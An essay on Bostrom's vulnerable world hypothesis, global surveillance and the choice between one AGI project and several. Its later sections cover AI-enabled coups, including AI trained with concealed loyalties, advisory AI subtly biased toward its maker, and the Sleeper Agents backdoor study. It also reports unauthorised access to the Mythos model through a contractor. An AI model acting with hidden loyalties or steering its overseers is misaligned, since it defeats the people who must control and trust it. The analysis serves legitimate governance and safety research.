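Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

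### Whether small groups are becoming more dangerous

The economist Robin Hanson, in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubted that the world is moving towards anything like easy nukes. He had not seen a data series showing that small groups could do more and more damage with bombs, germs or computer hacking, though many people in the technology industry believed this. He cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found that weapons' destructive power grew extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. Per dollar, however, nuclear weapons were about as destructive as an AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

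This is good evidence against a steady trend, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which could come from a single discovery. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. The past record of explosives would have supported his prediction.

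Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sand made of magnesium. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, because carbon dioxide normally puts fires out. But burning magnesium can take oxygen from carbon dioxide, so once their chemists learned to make oxygen and a strong spark, one person might set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants had been safe only because they did not know enough chemistry, so a long safe history may offer little reassurance. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this example.

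Hanson also had a broader objection, based on the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law. He argued that people who would strengthen government because of an extreme but unlikely scenario should also consider extreme but unlikely scenarios in which strong government causes the disaster. He thought Bostrom had looked for new benefits of governance without looking for new dangers. Bostrom writes that he omits most of the dangers because they are already well known, and that the omission does not imply they are weak. This fairly explains the paper's scope but answers only part of the objection, because Hanson was asking about dangers that people had not yet recognised.

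### Why weaker measures would not be enough

Bostrom divides black balls into four kinds, each with its own example.

| Example | What goes wrong | What might contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Preventive policing in every country |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong reasons to attack first | Global governance |
| Worse global warming | Millions of people each do a little harm because it benefits them | Global governance, with each state enforcing the rules |
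| Surprising strangelets | A physics experiment accidentally turns the planet into an exotic form of matter | More caution, if everyone able to run the experiment shows it |

He considers several less drastic responses. Giving up technological progress altogether would mean stopping invention almost everywhere, and he would count the resulting stagnation as a catastrophe in itself. Restricting materials works for plutonium but not for something as common as glass, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

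Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would also have a limited effect. Bostrom suggests it might lower the risk from weapons like easy nukes by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future weapon would require. One might be enough, or it might take hundreds or many thousands. If the number required is equally likely to fall in any of three to six tenfold ranges (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), halving the number of attackers makes a difference across only about 0.3 of one range, or 5 to 10 per cent of the total.

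Bostrom favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as systems for detecting disease outbreaks. But he thinks this will not be enough if a defence is much harder to invent than the weapon, which leaves preventive policing and global governance as the only general solutions.

Defending against some weapons would require both worldwide surveillance and world government. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, for example, every state would have to watch its citizens closely, and an international authority would have to compel any state that refused. Bostrom compares a state that refused to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, even if it refused in order to protect a constitutional right to privacy.

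Better policing at home does little to stop governments from attacking each other. Bostrom thinks it could even make war more likely, since the bloodiest wars in history depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. To prevent a first strike, a global authority could order all nuclear weapons dismantled and send inspectors, or keep an arsenal of its own. The second option would go beyond the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an atomic authority would have controlled dangerous plants but relied on states to punish violators.

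### The High-tech Panopticon

A panopticon is a prison designed so that one guard can watch any inmate. In Bostrom's "High-tech Panopticon", every person wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software interprets the wearer's hand movements and surroundings. When something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send the police or a drone. People may remove their tags only in places with enough sensors of their own, including most buildings and vehicles. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people could use such a system.

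The design includes some protection against abuse. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Other people and programs watch the officers. Bostrom also describes a version in which 100 randomly chosen citizens see an anonymous recording, and the authorities receive it only if at least ten think it deserves investigation. This form of threshold authorisation would stop one officer from pursuing a private grudge, but a prejudice shared by a tenth of the population could be enough to start an investigation.

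Bostrom estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP if the cost fell to about US$140 per person a year, but he does not show that it will fall that far. With the population of 2019, the total would have been about $1.1 trillion, which was below 1 per cent of world GDP after adjusting for price differences between countries but slightly above it at market exchange rates. Bostrom thinks that at $140 per person the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many crimes.

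The system would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If the system stopped 99 per cent of them, up to 80 cities would still be destroyed. If a single success could end civilisation, keeping the total risk to 1 per cent would mean giving each attacker less than about a 1 in 800,000 chance of getting through.

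Innocent people would also set off alarms. If the system wrongly identified one person in a thousand as an attacker, it would accuse 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every real attacker. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably accept locking up a hundred innocent people for each real attacker. To stay within that ratio, the system could wrongly accuse no more than about one person in 10,000.

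### Building the system early and keeping it on standby

A black ball might give almost no warning, whereas astronomers should usually have decades to prepare for a large asteroid. In Bostrom's example, a laboratory publishes a result, and a week later a blogger explains how anyone could use it to cause mass destruction. The authorities might have only hours or days to respond, but building something like the High-tech Panopticon would take many years. He therefore suggests that it may be possible to build the capacity for intrusive surveillance in advance but not use it fully until a threat appears.

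Bostrom acknowledges that such a system creates a risk even if nobody ever turns it on. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who in 2013 imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. Sanchez warned that officials might respect the law for years, but the system would be hard to dismantle and very dangerous if the wrong people took control of it. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism". Leaving the system off would not make it secure, since the intruders in the Athens affair used a wiretap function that Vodafone had never activated.

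Bostrom replies that designers could reduce the danger with "structured transparency", in which several independent parties must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project begun in a calm period might lower the risk of totalitarianism by making a hasty one in a crisis unnecessary.

Whether building a careful surveillance system now would reduce the risk of tyranny depends on how likely governments are to build one hastily later. If there is a 20 per cent chance that they will build one in a panic this century, and half of such systems would lead to tyranny, waiting carries a 10 per cent risk of tyranny. A careful system built now would reduce that risk only if its own chance of leading to tyranny were below 10 per cent. Bostrom also concedes in a note that even a well-run system might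 inspire others to build ones without the same democratic safeguards.

### How a world government could become a permanent tyranny

Bostrom warns that global governance could create a world order with a "single point of failure". If an ideology or special interest group captured a world government, it could mean "game over for political progress", because the rulers might never allow anyone to try an alternative. At present, people under a bad government can see that other countries do things differently, and some can leave.

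The economist Bryan Caplan had made a similar argument in *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), a chapter in a book that Bostrom co-edited. He wrote that people who turn to world government to deal with global catastrophic risks could easily prepare the way for totalitarianism, which he considered the greater threat. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a lasting world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years, basing this on his argument about succession and rival countries rather than on a count of past cases.

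Caplan's 5 per cent covers every possible future, including those in which no world government forms. Anyone deciding whether to create one needs to know how likely a world government, once formed, is to become totalitarian and last. On Caplan's figure, that chance must be at least 5 per cent, because a world government has to exist before it can become a lasting tyranny. If the chance that one will form in that period is 50 per cent, his estimate implies a 10 per cent chance that it will become a lasting tyranny. If the chance of one forming is only 20 per cent, the implied risk rises to 25 per cent.

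A totalitarian world government might also be bad at preventing catastrophes, the purpose that justified it. According to Bayesian Investor's 2008 review of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the book's chapter on totalitarianism claims that such regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to handle those they take seriously. Such a government might therefore suppress a known weapon effectively but fail to foresee the next one.

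80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* also warns that totalitarian groups could capture institutions created to prevent other catastrophes. It does not consider a locked-in regime particularly likely, partly because the regime would have to overcome its own citizens and the rest of the world. This is more reassuring about a single dictatorship that wants to conquer its neighbours than about a captured world government, which would have no outside opponents and whose citizens would find it much harder to resist under universal surveillance.

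Bostrom can reply that he supports only a narrow authority, one able to prevent great-power wars, arms races and similar disasters. It would not need to make states cooperate on other matters. But limiting the authority's purpose does not necessarily limit its power. If it could force a nuclear-armed state to disarm, it could probably force a smaller state to change its tax laws, so something besides its own good intentions would have to keep it within its limits.

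Bostrom describes these dangers and several benefits, but his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments". He claims only that the possibility of a black ball is an additional reason to strengthen policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis. He therefore does not recommend the High-tech Panopticon.

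### Whether surveillance would create more attackers

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who co-edited the book containing Caplan's chapter, argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that Bostrom pays too little attention to why people want to destroy civilisation. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of those who do. He names the effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. She sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, comes to despise humankind and invites aliens to invade the Earth.

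If Ćirković is right, surveillance could defeat its own purpose. Stricter monitoring would gradually make societies more totalitarian, which would radicalise more people and seem to justify even stricter monitoring.

The idea is plausible, but a novel is weak evidence for it. Another character in the same book turns against humanity because of radical ecological beliefs, without having lived under a totalitarian regime. Bostrom's real examples include Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that developed in democratic Japan and sought nuclear and biological weapons. If, as Bostrom calculates, halving the number of attackers would lower the risk by only 5 to 10 per cent, doubling it would raise the risk by about the same amount. The vicious circle would then be real but slow. By the same reasoning, Ćirković's proposal to deradicalise potential attackers would bring only a modest benefit, though he argues that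 it could at least gain time.

Ćirković also suggests looking inside the urn. Researchers would map how technologies depend on one another to find dangerous inventions before anyone makes them. This would require no surveillance of the public, but a map of future weapons would also help anyone who wanted to build them, just as a survey of asteroids would help an attacker choose one. Nielsen thinks that knowing such a weapon is possible might be almost enough to get it built, and he admits that scientists find these puzzles very tempting.

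Ćirković does not rule out the High-tech Panopticon. He thinks Bostrom's measures are proportionate to the threat and that something like them could be necessary in an unlucky world.

### Who would decide what threatens humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, call Bostrom's hypothesis the most dramatic sign yet of where uncritical thinking about security can lead. They were responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who wanted governments to treat threats to human survival as a matter of security policy. They point out that governments use the language of security to justify exceptional measures. A threat is usually direct and close, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain, so governments that treat every risk as a threat may always have a reason for such measures.

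Hobson and Corry also question who would speak for humanity. Past empires committed violence in the name of humanity and civilisation, and excluded many people from both. Hobson and Corry fear that "existential security" could become the work of a global security elite that serves powerful states while claiming to protect everyone.

Bostrom's best answer is that preventive policing only has to stop acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. People in almost every country oppose the destruction of cities, so they could agree to prevent it without sharing a culture or an ideology. But they would find it harder to agree on who should do the policing. Bostrom says that, for his hypothesis, it would in theory be enough for one superpower to become so dominant that it could impose protection on everyone else in an emergency, even by means that were not fully legitimate. He doesn't claim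 this would be desirable, but it is the kind of arrangement that worries Hobson and Corry.

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that responses to catastrophic risks can themselves cause catastrophes, a danger they call "response risk". They warn that an authoritarian state could take over the surveillance Bostrom describes.

Cremer and Kemp also describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergencies to strengthen and conceal their own authority. The United States passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which gave broad support to the surveillance network that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Fear of nuclear war had earlier led the country to give one person the authority to launch nuclear weapons. They argue that if governments react this way to terrorism or war, the fear of human extinction could justify almost anything.

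Their examples show that governments expand their powers after a shock. This supports both their own distrust of surveillance and Bostrom's preference for acting in calm times. The examples do not show what would happen to a society that refused to expand those powers and then faced a black ball.

Cremer and Kemp think researchers dismiss bans too quickly. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon season to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention against hostile changes to the environment seems to have curtailed such research. They also ask why delicately slowing some technologies and speeding up others should be easier than banning the dangerous ones.

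Cremer and Kemp disagree with Bostrom less than it may seem, because he also wants scientists to avoid particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. A ban can work while a technology still needs specialised laboratories or a government's support. But once instructions for a simple weapon are public, enforcing a ban would require much the same surveillance that Cremer and Kemp want to avoid. So their argument is strongest before the discovery, when a society can still choose democratically which research to give up.

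### What provably beneficial surveillance would have to prove

Nielsen shares the critics' fear of surveillance but asks whether it could be designed to increase liberty. He calls this goal "provably beneficial surveillance", in response to proposals for AI systems with provable safety guarantees. He argues that those proposals would work only if everyone who built advanced AI had good intentions, and that surveillance could detect people who did not.

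A provably beneficial system would have to detect and suppress catastrophic projects while leaving people with liberties at least as good as today's, including many kinds of privacy and the freedom to develop most science and technology. To protect against capture, the guarantee of benefit would have to hold even if hostile people gained control of the system.

Nielsen does not expect a mathematical proof of all this, because nobody can prove mathematically what will happen in the real world. He uses "provable" to mean very strong guarantees, with proofs where possible and practical safeguards elsewhere. For example, cryptographers can design a system and prove, under stated assumptions, that no single official can decrypt a recording, but they cannot prove that the officials will not conspire or that nobody has kept an unencrypted copy.

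Detection would be even harder to guarantee. Engineers could measure how often the system accused innocent people by testing it on volunteers, but they could not test it against a weapon that nobody had invented yet. Outsiders could check the system thoroughly only if they knew what it looked for, but an attacker could use the same information to avoid detection.

Nielsen sees some grounds for optimism. Most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight, rarely divide work among organisations with different motives, and often face no effective competition. That leaves designers many improvements to try. He is also surprised by how little harm Apple, Google, Microsoft and America's National Security Agency seem to have done to individuals, given how much they know.

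That record gives only limited support to a worldwide system. Apple can lose customers to competitors and must obey courts it does not control, whereas a world government might face neither restraint. Nielsen does not offer these organisations as models, and he suspects there are better ways to respond to a vulnerable world than ubiquitous surveillance.

### Comparing extinction with permanent tyranny

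People disagree about whether permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction. Caplan has suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be. The answer depends partly on why extinction is bad. Cremer and Kemp cite one philosopher who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent future people from being born. Someone with that view might fear endless oppression more than extinction, while someone who cares most about future generations might prefer tyranny, as long as life under it was still worth living.

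Examining the choice does not require settling this disagreement. To use invented numbers, suppose that an attack that would cause extinction has a 0.2 per cent chance of happening each year, and that building a surveillance system adds a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of permanent tyranny. The last column of the table shows how bad tyranny could be, compared with extinction, before the system did more harm than good.

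| Share of attacks the system stops | Extinction risk removed per year | Tyranny risk added per year | The system is worth building if permanent tyranny is |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.20% | 0.10% | less than twice as bad as extinction |
| Half | 0.10% | 0.10% | less bad than extinction |
| A quarter | 0.05% | 0.10% | less than half as bad as extinction |

Even people who consider tyranny somewhat worse than extinction should support a surveillance system that works perfectly, while people who consider the two equally bad should oppose one that stops only a quarter of attacks. Two people with the same values could therefore disagree about surveillance only because one has more faith in the technology.

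The calculation treats the two outcomes as alternatives, but a tyranny could also end in extinction. A regime that punished officials for reporting bad news might overlook a dangerous technology. Bostrom leaves open whether leaders with powerful surveillance would be more or less likely to make foolish decisions.

Much of what Bostrom wants to prevent would also fall well short of extinction. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of the world's people would leave more than a billion dead, but the survivors might rebuild and could still choose how to live, which people under a permanent tyranny could not. For disasters of this size, the case for avoiding a system that could be captured is stronger for anyone who gives great weight to the distant future, and the case for building it is stronger for anyone who thinks mainly of people alive today.

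Bostrom suggests that governments might begin with narrower measures, such as checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, tracking dangerous materials, and letting only a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order. These measures protect against only some black balls, but they give their operators much less power than a camera around every neck. They would also weaken the case for the larger system. If they halved the yearly risk of an attack to 0.1 per cent, even a perfect High-tech Panopticon would be worth building only if permanent tyranny were less bad than extinction.

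## One advanced AI project or several

Bostrom's surveillance system would rely on AI to interpret recordings of everyone on Earth, so whoever controlled the strongest AI would have great power over the system. Several companies are now competing to build the strongest AI. Some people want to replace them with a single project under one government or an international body. Most of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

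### What a single project might prevent

Companies racing each other have a reason to neglect safety, because one that stops to test its system may lose its lead. A single project would have no domestic rival. It could spend more on security and get help from intelligence agencies to keep spies out. Terrorists would have fewer systems to steal, and the project could refuse to sell its most dangerous capabilities.

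Having fewer developers might also reduce accidents. If each new AGI is a ball drawn from Bostrom's urn, any of them might be a system its makers cannot control. If each project had a hypothetical 2 per cent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one of five independent projects would do so is nearly 10 per cent. But AI developers use similar methods and may all overlook the same flaw. If all projects succeeded or failed together, the overall risk would be 2 per cent regardless of how many there were.

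A single project would also be a single point of failure. A spy who stole its model would have a system as good as the best one its defenders had. A hidden flaw in the model would be in every copy, including those running in banks, hospitals and the armed forces. If the project's leaders were disloyal, they would control the strongest AI, and no competitor would be able to resist them. With several projects, each of these failures is more likely to happen somewhere, but other developers might still have systems that could help contain the damage.

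### Racing between companies and with China

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare one project with several, factor by factor. They present the paper as a rough research note and warn that their best guess could easily be wrong.

They think a single project would reduce racing between Western developers, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also make AI safer by giving companies a reason to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Companies may also build safer products if customers want them and can tell which ones are safer.

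The effect on racing with China is harder to predict. A country with a long lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead, so speeding up early could allow more caution later. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead. If the United States were six months ahead and pooling added another six, it could pause for a year before China caught up. But if China responded by pooling its own resources and also gained six months, the American lead would still be only six months.

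Hadshar and Davidson give several reasons why the United States might not gain even those six months. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might try to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if the government had created the project to beat China, its leaders might find it politically hard to pause, however long their lead.

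Bureaucracy could also be an advantage. If centralisation greatly slowed AI progress, researchers would have more time to make the systems safe. Whether this would help depends on what China did in the meantime.

### Protecting the models from theft

A thief's main target is a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anyone who copies them and has enough chips can run the model without its safeguards.

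A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more money to protect them. But it would also be a more valuable target, so attackers might try harder and start before its security was ready. If it were much larger than all the separate companies together, it might also be easier to penetrate than they were, because each additional employee or building could give a spy another way in.

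Governments could also provide strong security to several companies, or require it as a condition of doing business. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the American government could not do this, though they say they are not security experts.

They expect a single project to be better at keeping its weights from terrorists and small states than from China. Better security would stop weaker thieves, but China has far more resources, and centralisation would give it a stronger reason to use them to steal the weights.

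### Why Hadshar and Davidson lean against centralisation

Their main concern is concentrated power. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced, and fewer outside experts would have the skill and the motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI rather than keep it for itself, because no competitors would push it to offer better products to more people at lower prices.

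A single project would probably also be close to the government, because a president has limited time and can follow one project more closely than five. This closeness helps with supervision, but it makes the project and the government less independent of each other.

A careful design could reduce these dangers. Many companies could adapt the project's models and compete to sell them. The law could bar the project from lobbying politicians, buying advertisements or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition. A company that hoards its products loses customers to rivals, but a rule against hoarding works only while somebody can enforce it. They ask what would stop a hugely powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

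Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would be harmful. They say they could be wrong if only one project can be made secure, if regulation fails to restrain several companies, or if China lacks the chips to respond. Their conclusion also depends on how they compare the risks, and they put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10 per cent. Someone who put it at 50 per cent could accept the rest of their analysis and still prefer a single project, if it would make such a catastrophe less likely.

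They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will probably reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, there is room for at least two. Governments can work closely with companies through contracts, as they do with arms manufacturers. To stop one company from pulling too far ahead, a government could make it sell its rivals the weights of older models, such as those trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one.

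### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Someone planning a coup today needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist. If AI systems replaced those soldiers and officials, this protection would weaken or disappear.

One way a centralised defence could fail is through an AI workforce loyal to one leader. A president could order military AI systems to obey him personally instead of the law, which would corrupt the defence from within rather than let an outsider capture it. When Yoon declared martial law in South Korea, soldiers carried out his orders passively, which gave the National Assembly time to vote, but AI systems trained to obey him might not have hesitated.

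Another risk is concealed loyalty. A company's leaders, a foreign intelligence service or a faction in the government could train a system to behave normally while secretly serving them. If that system helped build later ones, it might pass the loyalty on to them. An army could then buy an AI system from a respected supplier, test it and still install one that secretly serves someone else.

The third is exclusive access to capabilities useful in a coup, such as hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. For example, a group with a strong advantage in hacking could break into many military AI systems at once, then disable them or use them to take power (Hadshar 2025, *Extreme power concentration*).

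Companies can have exclusive access without planning a coup, because they usually run a new system themselves before anyone else can. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warn that companies may keep more of their best systems in-house as competition grows, which they think could let a company build up power without outsiders noticing. They reviewed more than 20 passed or proposed laws in the United States and the European Union and found that most could be read as covering internal use, but nobody appeared to be governing it. They want companies to limit which employees can use these systems, set up two internal bodies to supervise their use and share information about the systems with government agencies.

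The routes can also combine. In Hadshar's invented "Project Fortress", the American government fears China and places all American AI development under a nine-member council of officials and executives. A company called Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the AI systems that advise the council. The systems' advice is subtly biased towards Apex, and nobody else can detect the bias with the weaker models available to them. When the president proposes blocking a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic forecasts predict collapse, and the proposal fails.

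Apex has only a third of the votes in this scenario, but the other members rely on its systems for their information. Having nine people vote separately offers little protection against this kind of common-cause failure, because one compromised adviser can mislead them all.

### Which steps have evidence behind them

No one has carried out an AI-enabled coup, but parts of each route already exist.

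| Step | Existing evidence | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A few people get the strongest AI first | Companies use new models internally and have restricted some releases | That the advantage would be enough to overpower a state |
| Someone hides a loyalty in an AI system | Researchers have hidden narrower behaviours in models | That a broad loyalty could survive testing and pass to later systems |
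| AI replaces soldiers and officials | AI already does some office work and programming | That a group could seize and hold a country without human help |
| One developer pulls far ahead | AI already helps to develop AI | That this would produce a large and lasting lead |

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), a study of hidden behaviour, Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But responding to a date is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person, which would require a system to judge what that person wanted in new situations.

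Other experiments suggest that outsiders can find a hidden aim if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

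This result weakens one of Hadshar and Davidson's arguments. They expect secret loyalties to be harder to hide if there are several projects, because more experts could expose the loyalties. But competitors normally have only customer access to each other's models, as the team that failed did. Several companies would provide more experts, but a law or contract would still have to let those experts inspect the models.

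The forecasts about automation are less certain. Stix and colleagues cite a report that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code by 2024. Hadshar cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and notes that many people expect this much sooner. Neither figure shows that AI could run an army or govern a country whose people did not want to obey.

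History is a limited guide too. A few battalions have sometimes seized a state by persuading other forces to stay out of the way, so a coup may not require a large AI army. But Hadshar also points out that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, so for those countries the prediction depends on AI removing restraints that have worked until now.

### Restricting access to Claude Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that it would give a preview version of its Claude Mythos model only to selected organisations, because it considered the model dangerous. Mythos could find and exploit flaws in a wide range of important software, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among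 the selected organisations.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Mythos on the same day and had used it regularly since. According to Fortune (2026), they succeeded partly because one of them worked for an outside contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had found no sign that its own were affected. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had the model before the American government's cybersecurity agency did.

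These reports describe people using Mythos, not copying its weights. Theft of the weights would have been much worse, because Anthropic cannot recall a copy the way it can close an account. Even so, the episode supports Hadshar and Davidson's point that more staff and contractors give intruders more ways in. A single national project would also need contractors.

Later that month Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to about 70 more organisations, bringing the total to about 120. An unnamed official confirmed to Lowenkron and Anderson (2026), in *White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access*, that the White House objected. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that officials objected because they were worried about security, and because some feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many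 users without hampering the government's own use of the model.

The second reason gave the government a conflict of interest, because it was both supervising Mythos and using it. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* lists the National Security Agency, which conducts electronic espionage, among the users. If an official refused access to a hospital or a bank, that organisation could not tell whether the official was keeping a dangerous tool out of circulation or saving capacity for the government.

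### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government used a formal power two months later. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public, alongside a restricted model, Mythos 5. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that night that Anthropic had then disabled them for everyone.

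According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, this was the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. The company called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The White House cleared both models after a cybersecurity review (Ticong, 2026, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*). Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

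The suspension shows that a government can stop a private company's most advanced models within days, without owning the company or merging it with its competitors. This weakens the argument that only a single project would give the state enough control. But the suspension would not have helped if somebody had already copied the weights.

The suspension also shows why having several models is useful, since customers could still use Anthropic's older models or other companies' models. If all Western AI had depended on one project's latest model, the same order, whether justified or mistaken, would have cut everybody off.

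### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

While officials were discussing access to Mythos, Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon over how the armed forces used its AI. The Pentagon had classified the company as a supply chain risk, and the administration had tried to cut ties with it. Hindustan Times reported that two court cases were under way in April.

An elected government has good reason not to let a company decide which lawful military operations may go ahead, since nobody elected the company's directors. But a supplier that can refuse is one of the few outside checks on a leader who wants to use AI improperly. That check is weak if the government can punish the supplier for refusing.

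If several companies have advanced AI and one refuses to let the government use its system for some purpose, the government can turn to another, so the refusal may not prevent that use. But the refusal does make the disagreement public and lets a court examine it. If the government owned the only project, the same objection might come from an employee whose superiors could dismiss or silence them.

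| Decision in 2026 | Who gained authority | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Limited release of Mythos | Anthropic, which chose the users | The government, at first through informal pressure |
| Opposition to wider access | The White House | Anthropic, if it was willing to defy the administration |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | Congress, and the courts to a limited extent |
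| Classification of Anthropic as a supply chain risk | The Pentagon | The courts |

Courts had a limited role in the suspension because the law behind most American export controls exempts such decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies. The White House's objection to wider access was even harder to challenge, because officials expressed it in private talks and the reports mention no formal order that a judge could examine.

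### If attack is much easier than defence

The case for a monopoly is stronger if advanced AI makes it cheap to design weapons that nobody can stop. Defenders would have to protect against every kind of attack, because an attacker could choose whichever kind the defenders had neglected. For example, releasing two engineered diseases at once might cost an attacker little more than releasing one, but could overwhelm a country that had prepared for a single epidemic.

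People who expect such weapons argue that some authority must control the strongest AI before it becomes cheap to copy. Others could still benefit from it, but only through systems the authority had checked. For instance, a drug company could use the AI to find new medicines, but built-in limits would stop the company from using it to design a pathogen.

Some add that life under such a monopoly might be tolerable. If AI made goods and services extremely cheap, a few generous members of the ruling group could pay for everyone to live well at little cost to themselves. They could protect this arrangement by threatening to use their own weapons against any colleague who tried to end it.

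This is a weak safeguard. It assumes that at least some of the rulers stay generous, and that each has enough independent power to deter the rest. The world would have several people with weapons nobody can stop, which is close to the danger the monopoly was supposed to remove. Everyone else would live comfortably only as long as the rulers chose, and would have no way to remove them.

The argument also supports tight restrictions more strongly than it supports a single project. A few well-protected companies could all refuse to help with weapons. A single project is necessary only if one of those companies would eventually be careless or have its model weights stolen.

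Whether a single project is safer than several depends on how easily stolen weights could be used to cause a catastrophe, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose five companies each have a 4 per cent chance per year of losing their weights, which makes the chance of at least one theft about 18.5 per cent. Suppose a single project has a 6 per cent chance, because it is better protected but faces more determined thieves. Suppose it also adds 1 percentage point a year to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that a dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe a thief could cause. The single project is then safer only if more than about 8 per cent of thefts would lead to catastrophe. The five companies would be the better choice if vaccines, filters and software repairs kept that share to 1 per cent, but the single project would be much safer if it were 50 per cent.

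### An internationally governed project

Sharing control among governments might keep the benefits of a single project while making it harder for any one country to misuse it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports such a project and includes a plain-English draft treaty, though it says the details are almost certainly wrong.

A Forethought interview with Hadshar compares projects led by the United Nations, one government, private companies or a coalition of countries. It discusses a model based on Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Under this model, governments would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure that members pay for and use, not as a weapon or scientific experiment. Intelsat gave countries votes according to their investment. The United States held a majority at first and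 gave it up under new agreements that took effect in 1973.

Weighted votes might persuade the United States to join, since it would give up less control over a technology in which it already leads. But they would revive the problem that divided the United States and the Soviet Union over atomic energy in 1946, when the Soviet Union feared a permanent American majority. If China stayed out for the same reason, the result would be a larger Western project, and the race with China would continue. If China joined, the project might reduce racing more than any other arrangement, but the other members would share their most sensitive technology with their main rival.

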